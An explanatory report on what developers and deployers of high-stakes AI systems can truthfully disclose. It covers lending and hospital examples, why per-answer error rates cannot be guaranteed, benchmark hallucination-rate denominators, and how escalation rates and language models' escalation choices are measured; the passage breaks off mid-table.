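# Disclosing process and audit evidence for AI systems in high-stakes use

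## What high-stakes AI systems are and what can be reported about them

Banks, hospitals, car makers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions that affect people, or to prepare decisions for staff to approve. Some of these decisions do serious harm when they are wrong, and nobody can promise that a particular one is right. The organisations that build and run the systems can still count and publish much about how the work is done, such as how many cases go to a person and how often that person disagrees with the system. These counts are process evidence. Audit evidence is what an examiner reports after checking the system, the records or the counts.

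Consumer lending is a well-documented example. Upstart, a US company, builds a model that screens loan applications, and more than 100 banks and credit unions lend through it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2020), described the process in a letter to Upstart. The bank sets its own eligibility requirements. For applicants who meet them, the model estimates the risk and assigns a maximum amount and an interest rate. The application succeeds if that rate falls within the limits of the bank's loan programme. If a bank using this model turns someone down, what could it truthfully say about the refusal?

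What can be reported about an AI system depends on who is asking. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a review of frameworks for reducing AI risk, describes transparency as something owed to users, regulators and the public. In lending, the bank uses the model, while the applicant is affected by the result and may never see the model, so "affected person" describes the applicant better than "user".

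A person affected by an AI system's decision mostly wants facts about their own case and a way to contest the decision. In its application for the Bureau's letter, Upstart (2020) listed what its applicants receive, including a formal notice if the lender refuses them. If a consumer report (a data company's file on someone's financial history) contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Banks in Colorado will soon also have to show refused customers the data that the AI used, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. No lender can tell applicants how likely their own refusal is to be mistaken, because its error figures are averages over many applicants.

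Regulators can ask for much more, partly because they can keep it confidential. In its letter, the CFPB promised that for up to 36 months it would not act against Upstart over alleged discrimination by the model, provided Upstart met several conditions. Upstart had to announce significant changes before making them, supply technical documentation and performance reports, and test the model's accuracy and its effects group by group. It also had to give the Bureau access to the code behind this testing plan. The plan stayed confidential, but the public received a summary.

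The public usually sees totals. In its results for the previous year, Upstart (2026) stated that more than 90% of its loans were "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart". According to the definition in the release, the company divides the loans that required no human involvement on its side by all the loans made in the same period. It counts human involvement from the first request to the payment of the money for personal loans, but only up to approval for car loans and home-equity credit lines. Refused applications appear in neither number, and, as the definition is worded, work by the partner bank's own staff would not count as human involvement. The figure may be correct, but a reader cannot learn from it how many people the system turned down without anyone looking at the file.

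### High-stakes use, developers and deployers

A high-stakes use is one in which a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, safety, liberty, income or rights, or can harm many people at once. Examples include renewing a prescription, refusing a loan and steering a car. Whether a system is high-stakes depends on how it is used. A bank might use the same language model to draft holiday greetings and to summarise loan files for its credit officers, and only the second use is high-stakes. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) considered which systems auditors should examine and concluded that high risk is hard to designate apart from a specific context of use. The categories that legislators have set do not always match this ordinary sense of the term.

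The developer, called the "provider" in European Union law, is the organisation that builds an AI model or system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital, a bank or a public agency. In the loan case, Upstart is the developer and the lending bank is the deployer. This split is common in lending, according to Upstart, which told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, that the vast majority of financial institutions lack the data-science staff to build such a product themselves.

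In other cases, one organisation may fill both roles, or several may share them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which develops the model behind ChatGPT, runs it for customers and provides the application. By contrast, the French company Mistral developed a model that Microsoft hosts and other companies can build products on.

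Developers and deployers can disclose different things because they hold different facts. A developer has records of the training data and design choices, and the results of tests run before release. It usually does not know what happened to a particular patient or borrower. The deployer has case logs showing the system's inputs and outputs and what staff then did, and it also receives complaints and appeals. A hospital can hold many such records, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* includes among them the number of alerts the system raises, how often clinicians override it, how long they take to respond, safety events and patient outcomes.

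A company that hosts a model for others is an intermediate case. It can see how much traffic passes through, and perhaps from which industries, but its customers expect it not to inspect the content. Upstart is also an intermediate case. It runs the platform on which people apply, so it can count requests and loans that a bank with its own application system would have to count itself.

Some questions need facts from both the developer and the organisation using the system. To find out whether a loan model does as well in use as it did in testing, someone has to compare the developer's test results with the bank's repayment records, and often nobody does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a paper on accountability in AI supply chains, gives three reasons why the organisation using a system may be unaware of its risks. Companies further up the chain may withhold what they know,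 probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' components interact, and so appear only once the system is in use. For medical systems, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that hospitals and suppliers agree on who monitors what when they arrange the purchase.

### Structure, process and outcome

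Decades earlier, health care faced a similar problem of judging the quality of work when results are slow to appear and have many causes. The physician Avedis Donabedian sorted the approaches into three types in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), and health services still use his classification. The hospital examples below follow *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

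| Kind of measure | What it describes | Hospital example | AI loan-screening example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The setting: staff, equipment, organisation | Share of physicians with board certification | Whether the bank has staff trained to review the model's refusals |
| Process | What people and systems do with the cases | Share of people who receive a recommended immunisation | Share of applications that the system passes to a loan officer |
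| Outcome | Results in the world | Share of patients who die as a result of surgery | Share of approved borrowers who fail to repay |

Structure is the easiest to observe, since an inspector can see equipment and check qualifications. Judging care by structure assumes that good settings produce good work, but Donabedian warned that this connection is often not well established. Process measures assess whether practitioners applied what the profession currently regards as good care. They require someone to define good care beforehand, and he thought the resulting judgements were less stable and less final than those based on outcomes.

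He called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of quality but also listed their drawbacks. They may result from factors other than the care, some take decades to appear, and a bad total does not show what went wrong. Lending has all three problems. A borrower may default years later because of an illness that no screening could have foreseen, and a rise in defaults might come from the model, the bank's own rules or a recession. Lending has a further problem because a refused applicant has no repayment record. The bank's outcome data therefore omit the mistake that matters most to the applicant, which is refusing someone who would have repaid.

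The three kinds are not fully separate. Donabedian described a chain in which each step is the result of the one before and the means to the next, so the line between process and outcome is partly a matter of choice. According to AHRQ, most publicly reported health care measures are process measures.

### Four kinds of evidence

The escalation rate is the share of cases that a system passes to a person instead of deciding them itself. A loan system might escalate an application when documents conflict or the applicant's situation is unlike anything in its training data. Upstart counts only loans made in its automated share, so subtracting that share from 100% would not give the escalation rate.

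Reports on human review can include an agreement rate and an override rate. The agreement rate is the share of reviewed outputs that a human reviewer accepts, and the override rate is the share of outputs that a person with authority changes or rejects. When affected people can appeal, reports can also include an overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed.

A risk classification assigns a system, a model or a single case to a named level of risk under stated rules. A bank might classify every loan application above a certain amount as high risk and require a loan officer's signature. A reader can learn from the level how much care the rules require, but not how well the system performs.

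An audit finding is an auditor's report of how the evidence they examined compares with a stated criterion. For example, an auditor might check whether the approval rates of two groups of applicants differ by more than a limit set in advance. Auditors call the confidence a reader may place in the conclusion the assurance level, and it depends on the audit's scope, access and methods.

In Donabedian's terms, escalation rates and the results of human review are process measures. A risk classification is closer to a structural measure, since it determines which safeguards apply to a case. Audit findings can concern structure, process or outcomes. An auditor may check whether reviewers are trained, whether they review the cases they should, or whether borrowers were harmed.

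### Measuring, disclosing and verifying

Measuring means producing a figure under a fixed definition. Disclosing means giving that figure to someone outside the organisation, and verifying means having someone other than its producer check it against the underlying evidence. People often confuse the three, and "transparency" can mean any of them. Saeri and colleagues keep some of these distinctions by classifying testing and monitoring under operations, and disclosure and access for outside examiners under transparency and accountability.

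An organisation can measure how its system is used, report to a regulator or make public claims, and it can do any one of these without the others. A bank may track its override rate for years without disclosing it. It may give information to its regulator but withhold it from the public, as happened with the confidential parts of Upstart's testing plan. It may also announce that "a human reviews every refusal" without having counted anything. Some developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have released summary statistics on how people use their systems, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes disclosure overall as limited.

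Upstart's history shows how verified and unverified statements can appear together. In 2020 the company and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor of Upstart's lending model. The firm and its technical partners tested the model with data that Upstart supplied. The firm's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), restates two main findings about an earlier version of the model. The monitor found no quantitative evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. It did find an approval gap that disadvantaged Black applicants. The gap was large enough to call for a search for a fairer model, but did not in itself prove unlawful discrimination. The monitor added that its method could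 not rule out proxies that form inside the model when inputs combine.

Those findings are verification, though with limits. The same report also includes Upstart's statement that it had begun using a new technique to search for fairer models and had found it effective. Upstart gave the monitor a summary of its results, but the monitor did not validate the details. So the company had measured and disclosed its results, but no outsider had checked them. A hurried reader could easily assume the monitor had verified the claim because it appears in an independent monitor's report.

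Verification did not settle everything. Although both had access to the model and the test results, Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much predictive accuracy a fairer model may lose before the company can reasonably reject it. They had no shared criterion for deciding this, and more data would not have supplied one.

Who checks an AI system matters as much as whether anyone does. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) breaks accountability into an actor who provides information, a forum that evaluates it, and consequences that follow. A developer that keeps its figures in-house produces the evidence, judges it and decides what to do about it. NTIA similarly considers disclosure valuable mainly to the extent that it contributes to accountability, and holds that audits should at least be able to validate a company's claims about its system's performance,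 limitations and controls.

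## Why an error rate cannot be promised for each answer

An average error rate describes all the cases in a defined population, such as every loan application a bank received in a year. A subgroup error rate describes some of those cases, such as applications from self-employed people. The per-answer error rate is the probability that one particular answer, such as the bank's refusal of one applicant, is wrong, given all the information the system had about the case. Counting errors can establish an average rate, and a subgroup rate if the subgroup has enough cases, but it cannot establish a per-answer rate without assumptions that the data do not confirm.

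### Averages, subgroups and single answers

Suppose a bank's system decides 100,000 loan applications in a year, and 2% of them are unusual, for example because the applicant has income from several countries.

| Applications | Number | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 0.5% | 490 |
| Unusual | 2,000 | 25.5% | 510 |
| All | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

The bank could publish a correct error rate of 1% and still mislead every unusual applicant. These applicants are 2% of the total but receive slightly over half of the wrong decisions, so their risk of a wrong decision is more than 25 times the published rate.

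Publishing a rate for each group is better, but each rate may still be an average over applicants with very different error rates. The 25.5% could be the average of a 1% error rate for half of the unusual applicants and a 50% error rate for the other half. The bank can keep dividing the groups, but each division leaves fewer cases to count. Eventually each group contains one applicant, and the bank can't estimate an error rate from a single right or wrong decision.

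The overall error rate limits how high a group's error rate can be. If the system errs on 1% of all cases, a group that makes up 2% of them can have an error rate of at most 50%, because at that rate it would account for every error. But a group that makes up 1% or less could have an error rate as high as 100%.

### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Conformal prediction is a widely used statistical method that turns a model's single prediction into a range and guarantees how often such ranges contain the true value. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor wants to state a range that has a 95% chance of being right. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

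1. Divide the records of past patients into two parts and fit a prediction model to the first part. Any kind of model will do.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome for each patient in the second part, and note how far each prediction missed.
3. Sort these misses from smallest to largest. If the second part has 99 patients and the target is 95%, take the 95th smallest miss. Suppose it is 6 mmHg, the usual unit of blood pressure.
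4. For a new patient, state the model's prediction plus or minus that amount. A predicted drop of 12 mmHg becomes a range of 6 to 18.

The guarantee depends on ranking the misses by size. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 earlier ones, the new miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the earlier misses. This argument requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds even for a poor model, though the ranges will be wide.

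Statisticians call this property marginal coverage. Let X stand for what the doctor knows about the new patient, Y for the true outcome and C(X) for the range. The guarantee is then

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the permitted share of misses, here 5%. The probability covers the arrival of the patient as well as the outcome, so it is an average over everyone who might come to the clinic. As Barber and colleagues point out, the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet the guarantee, provided that they were right often enough for older patients.

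### The impossibility result

An individual patient would want conditional coverage, which fixes the patient's own characteristics x:

P(Y is in C(X), given that X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x.

Barber and colleagues restate a theorem about this condition that Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014. Suppose a method uses a finite number of past cases and meets the condition for every possible distribution of the data. Then its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every x that does not have a positive probability of recurring exactly, and a patient learns nothing from a range of infinite length.

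*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) gives the intuition. When characteristics vary continuously, no past patient matches the new one exactly, so the records do not directly show how outcomes vary among people exactly like the new patient. Records of similar patients help only if similar patients have similar outcomes, and the theorem does not allow the method to assume that. The new patient might respond much as similar patients did, or the response might change abruptly at just this combination of age, history and symptoms. The same past records are consistent with both possibilities, so the doctor cannot tell which is true and the range has to include both outcomes. Because the second outcome could be any distance from the first, no finite range is wide enough for every possibility.

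One useless method does satisfy the condition. The doctor picks 95% of patients at random and predicts that their blood pressure will change by some number, without saying which. The doctor gives the rest an empty range, which is always wrong. Each patient then has exactly a 95% chance of receiving a correct statement but learns nothing about how their blood pressure will change.

The theorem concerns ranges for numerical outcomes, but error rates pose the same difficulty. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0, the per-answer error rate is the average score among cases exactly like this one. Lee and Ren cite later papers that prove similar impossibility results for such averages.

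An analyst can still estimate an individual risk. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds without assumptions about the data. An analyst who assumes that outcomes vary smoothly across similar patients can achieve approximate individual coverage, and the approximation improves as records accumulate, but the promise is only as good as that assumption. If the system receives only an age band and a sex, identical cases recur and the analyst can count the errors among them, but the result is a subgroup rate. For a language model that reads whole case files, the difficulty remains in practice because, although text is not strictly continuous, long inputs almost never repeat.

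### What weaker guarantees achieve

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could at least guarantee coverage in every subgroup above a certain size, such as every group that makes up 10% or more of the patients. A doctor can guarantee 95% coverage in each such group by aiming for 99.5% overall. Misses then affect 0.5% of patients, and even if all of them fell in a single group of 10%, that group's miss rate would be 5%. But the ranges become very wide, and the paper's main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better. The requirement is too broad, because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

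Guarantees become useful when someone names the groups in advance. A hospital can define men under 25, men aged 25 to 35 and so on, apply conformal prediction separately within each group, and promise 95% coverage in each. Lee and Ren note that every group needs enough observations, so dividing a small dataset into many groups yields little. Barber and colleagues also studied a guarantee for every neighbourhood of similar patients. It works when there are many more patients than measurements per patient. If the hospital records more than twice as many measurements per patient as it has patients, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee requires prediction intervals as wide as those needed to protect every subgroup.

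Later methods relax the target in other ways. A 2025 method by Gibbs and colleagues, which Lee and Ren describe, allows the named groups to overlap, so a patient can benefit from both a promise for people under 25 and one for people with diabetes. Hore and Barber (2023) make the promise for a randomly altered version of the patient's data, which makes it harder to interpret.

Lee and Ren treat the miss rate as varying from patient to patient, and they limit an average that gives high rates extra weight. Their main version uses the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared rates. In the loan example, the ordinary average of the error rates is 1%, but the root mean square is 3.6% because the 25.5% rate counts for more. If the root mean square is 5%, at most 1% of cases can have a rate of 50% or more, whereas an ordinary average of 5% would allow up to 10% of cases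 to have such rates.

Their guarantee is exact for a finite sample and needs no assumption about the distribution. In simulations and on a dataset about abalone, the method stayed close to its target. Where ordinary conformal prediction already worked about equally well for all cases, the new method gave similar ranges. But the guarantee applies to miss rates averaged over similar cases. It limits how many people face a high rate, but no one can use it to find out whether they are one of them.

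### What goes wrong after launch

All of these methods assume that new cases resemble the past cases that set the margins. That assumption often fails in hospitals, as Kellogg, Ye and colleagues explain in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025). A model trained for one task, such as predicting sepsis, gets worse as the patients and their outcomes change. The paper does not treat decline as inevitable in the same way for large language models, because nobody trained them for one task in one population. Their performance still varies with the wording of prompts, the setting and changes in medical knowledge, and Kellogg and colleagues expect it to differ between populations in ways that may not be predictable.

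A vendor may also update a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, without the hospital knowing. An error rate measured in March may therefore not apply to the model the staff are using in June.

Measuring errors also requires knowing the right answer. For loans, that answer comes late, or never if the loan is refused. Two physicians may disagree about whether a detail missing from a hospital-stay summary matters, so the error rate depends partly on who judges. Kellogg and colleagues describe a shortage of reference answers and a growing use of second AI models as judges. Mistakes by these models affect the measured error rate, so the paper also calls for checks on the judge models.

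Some groups of inputs with high error rates are discovered only by accident or by pooling evidence. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model for three kinds of summary. Staff notice missing information in each kind, but too rarely to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the three sets of reports, it finds that the model omits information if the input exceeds a certain length. Long inputs had a high error rate all along, but nobody had thought to define them as a group.

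### How many cases a low error rate requires

Even an average error rate is an estimate if it comes from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain the sampling makes it. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and find 10 wrong, the estimate is 1% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The 95% means that, over many samples, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

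When a test finds no errors, the true error rate p may still be above zero. The chance that n independent cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher rate would make an error-free result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

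| Cases checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Dividing a sample into subgroups can leave few cases in some of them. A random sample of 1,000 decisions from the loan example would contain about 20 unusual ones. If 5 of those were wrong, the interval for the unusual group's error rate would run from about 9% to 49%. To obtain 300 unusual cases, the bank would have to check about 15,000 random decisions or draw a separate sample from that group.

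The rule of three also assumes that the cases are a random sample from the relevant population, that they are independent and that reviewers catch every error. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the bound doubles to about 6/n. A developer that runs 30,000 near-copies of the same easy case has far less evidence than the table suggests. A larger sample also does not turn an average into a per-answer rate. Checking a million decisions would measure the bank's 1% average error rate very precisely, but the error rate for unusual applicants would still be 25.5%.

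### Stated confidence and the choice of denominator

A model could in principle report a confidence level with each answer. These levels are useful if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right. Even perfect calibration would hold only on average, across all the answers with the same stated confidence. Many current models also fail at the simpler task of declining to answer when they lack the information needed, which matters if a system uses its own confidence to decide which cases to escalate.

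AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, among them health and law. For the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

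In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and a partial answer or none to the rest. The figure is not the share of all its answers that are false, because the denominator excludes correct answers.

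Other denominators give very different figures. The benchmark's net score is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can calculate the missing rates. The table includes these rates for two Anthropic models and two Google models, using the results page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "About" marks a calculated figure, and the last column excludes partial answers.

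| Model and effort setting | Correct, out of all questions | "Hallucination rate": wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 7% |
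| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers overall, because it can answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer on which to guess. The last column would matter most to someone who acts on a model's answers, and the hallucination rate to someone deciding whether the model can recognise questions it can't answer.

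A system can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because one that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier edition of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

The figures also depend on the version and settings. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort and 11% with high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra scored 50% on the revised benchmark in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% in November. The rise from 50% to 59% does not by itself mean more wrong answers. If the share of correct answers had risen from 60% to 70% over the same period, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from 20% to about 18% of all questions.

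The questions changed as well. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, and most net scores fell although the models were the same. A hospital likewise cannot adopt a benchmark's error rate as its own, because its patients' questions differ from the benchmark's and its staff may use the model with different settings and sources of information.

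### What a developer or deployer can promise

An organisation can truthfully report an average error rate if it states the population, the period, the version and the confidence interval. It should also say what counted as an error. For the loan example, with invented dates and samples, the bank might write:

> In 2025, version 4.2 of the system decided 100,000 personal-loan applications at its standard settings. Two loan officers checked a random sample of 3,000 decisions against the bank's written policy. They agreed that 30 were wrong, a rate of 1.0% (95% confidence interval: 0.7% to 1.4%). In a separate random sample of 400 applications from people with income from several countries, they agreed that 102 were wrong, a rate of 25.5% (21% to 30%).

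An applicant with income from several countries learns far more from the second rate than from the first, but neither rate is the probability that refusing this particular applicant was a mistake. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to declare levels of accuracy, and the levels they can declare are averages of this kind.

The statement describes decisions already made. To apply it to next year's applicants, the bank has to assume that they will resemble past applicants and that the lending policy and the model will stay much the same. If the developer replaces version 4.2 with version 4.3, the bank has no checked decisions from the new version at first. It can use the old figures for version 4.3 only if someone has tested how often the two versions decide the same application differently.

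## Escalation rates

An AI system that cannot guarantee correct answers can still refer doubtful cases to a person. Its escalation rate is the share of cases it refers. If a bank's system receives 10,000 loan applications and sends 2,000 to loan officers, the rate is 20%. The bank can count escalations without knowing which decisions were right, so it can publish this rate long before it has reliable error figures. The rate does not show whether the system escalated the right cases.

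### What counts as an escalation

Several other events resemble escalations, and a count that includes them has a different meaning.

| Event | What happens | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The system passes a case to a person, who decides it | The system sends an application with conflicting pay records to a loan officer |
| Abstention | The system gives no answer because it lacks grounds for one | The system reports that it cannot estimate the applicant's income |
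| Refusal | The system declines a request because a rule forbids it | The system declines to show one customer another customer's file |
| Override | A person changes or rejects the system's output | A loan officer approves an application that the system turned down |
| Emergency stop | A person or a safety mechanism halts the system | The bank switches the system off after it approves every application for an hour |

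An abstention becomes an escalation only if someone has arranged for a person to receive the case. Otherwise, the applicant may be left waiting. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a set of rules for work that people and AI agents share, separates the two steps. An agent that lacks evidence declares an abstention and states the category, and a coordinating program then opens an escalation to the right person or group.

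### Warranted and missed escalations

An escalation is warranted if the case needed a person. The simplest test is whether the system would have decided the case wrongly, although an organisation may also count cases that its rules reserve for people. With this test, an organisation can calculate:

- **Share of escalations that were warranted:** warranted escalations divided by all escalations.
- **Missed escalations:** cases that the system decided itself and should have passed to a person.
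- **Residual error rate:** wrong decisions divided by all the cases that the system decided itself.

Suppose two systems each receive the same 10,000 cases, and each would get 500 of them wrong if it decided them all.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Escalation rate | 20% | 20% |
| Warranted escalations | 450 | 100 |
| Share of escalations that were warranted | 22.5% | 5% |
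| Missed escalations | 50 | 400 |
| Cases the system decided itself | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Residual error rate | 0.6% | 5% |

Both organisations would publish an escalation rate of 20%, yet System B leaves eight times as many wrong decisions in place. System B does no better than chance at choosing which cases to escalate, because a random selection of 2,000 of the 10,000 cases would catch 100 of the 500 errors on average.

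The reviewers' mistakes also affect accuracy. If they decide 90% of the escalated cases correctly, System A and its reviewers together get 97.5% of all cases right. System B and its reviewers get 94% right, which is worse than the 95% System B would get without review. This happens because the reviewers correct most of its 100 escalated errors but get some of the 1,900 escalated cases wrong that it would have decided correctly.

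An organisation can find its warranted escalations by recording, before a person sees each case, what the system would have decided. Missed escalations are harder to find because nobody looks at those cases, so someone has to check a random sample of them. In a sample of 400 of the 8,000 cases, a checker would expect two or three errors by System A and 20 by System B. Three errors give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.2% for the residual error rate, and 20 errors give about 3.1% to 7.6%. A few hundred checks can therefore distinguish two systems that have the same escalation rate.

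### When a system should escalate

The best escalation rate depends on what reviews and errors cost. Let p be the chance that the system's own decision is right, r the cost of a review and e the cost of an error. If the system decides the case, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × e. If it escalates, the cost is r. Escalating is cheaper when

r < (1 − p) × e,

which is the same as

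p < 1 − r/e.

If making an error is four times as bad as doing a review, the system should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. A system that renews prescriptions, like the one in a Utah pilot, therefore needs a higher threshold than one that recommends films.

With a high threshold, most escalations turn out to be unnecessary. A system with a 99% threshold should escalate a case it has a 98% chance of getting right, even though reviewers will find nothing to correct in 98 out of 100 such cases. A low share of warranted escalations may therefore reflect a sensible policy when errors are serious, so System A's 22.5% is not a sign of failure.

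*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the system's estimates of p are accurate. It also shows that a consistent bias in the estimates raises that cost. A system that overestimates p by 10 percentage points and uses a 75% threshold will act on its own whenever the true p is at least 65%. As the previous section explained, nobody can guarantee p for a single answer, so even a well-calibrated system applies the rule to an estimate that holds only on average.

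The formula also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they make mistakes at rate q, each escalation costs r + q × e, and the threshold falls to 1 − q − r/e. For example, if an error costs 20 times as much as a review and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls from 95% to 85%.

Deciding whose costs to include in the formula is harder. Suppose a review costs a bank $50, and wrongly refusing a loan costs the bank $500 in lost profit and the applicant $5,000. The bank would set the threshold at 90% if it counted only its own loss, but at about 99% if it also counted the applicant's. A bank can therefore follow the formula correctly and still escalate far too few cases from the applicant's point of view.

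### How language models decide when to escalate

In experiments published in April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this choice: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Small 24B. The models came out between December 2023 (Mixtral 8x7B) and early 2026 (the Qwen3.5 models), so all are older than today's leading models.

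In each task, the models chose between two options, and the researchers could compare that choice with a human record. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user had rated higher. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, served as a robustness check. A loan prediction counted as correct if it matched the lender's decision, regardless of whether the applicant would repay.

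Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt usually included an accuracy figure for similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers compared cases with different figures to see how accurate a prediction had to be before a model would act on it. They fitted a straight line to each model's results and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation.

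The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold above 100% would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, so replacing it with GPT-5-mini could sharply reduce a company's escalation rate even if accuracy stayed the same.

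The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, measured how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had previously produced the same escalation rate. This method assumes that a model responds to its own estimate as it does to a figure in the prompt. The inferred accuracy was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition.

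Prompting improved the models' choices by different amounts. With errors four times as costly as reviews, Qwen3.5-9B made the cost-saving choice in 62.0% of cases. Stating the costs in the prompt raised this to 63.9%, and letting the model reason at length left it almost unchanged at 61.9%, but doing both raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini started at 64.7% and rose to 75.8% with costs alone, 73.2% with more reasoning alone and 87.1% with both.

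Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) had the largest effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the prompt, calculated the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly in at least 98% of tests on every task, including the film task, which was not in its training. When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks the researchers rechecked. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it fell to between 48% and 68% because the model had not learned how often its own predictions were right and made up an accuracy figure that was usually too high. A bank that used such a model would still have to supply accuracy figures from checked cases.

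### Equal accuracy with unequal review

Two systems can be equally accurate and still need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) demonstrated this with 16 AI systems that audited patient records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered yes, no or indeterminate, and stated its confidence as a percentage. Indeterminate was sometimes the correct answer.

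The researchers split 750 cases in half. On the first half, they chose a confidence threshold for each system, and answers below it would go to a clinician. They then tested the same threshold on the second half. A system passed if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on the combined accuracy of the system and its reviewers was at least 76%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 29.6%. The difference came mainly from how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 gave the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, with ties counted as half.

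No clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would decide 90% of them correctly, and the result depends heavily on that assumption:

| Assumed share of reviews that are right | GPT-5.4: cases sent to review | Claude Sonnet 5: cases sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
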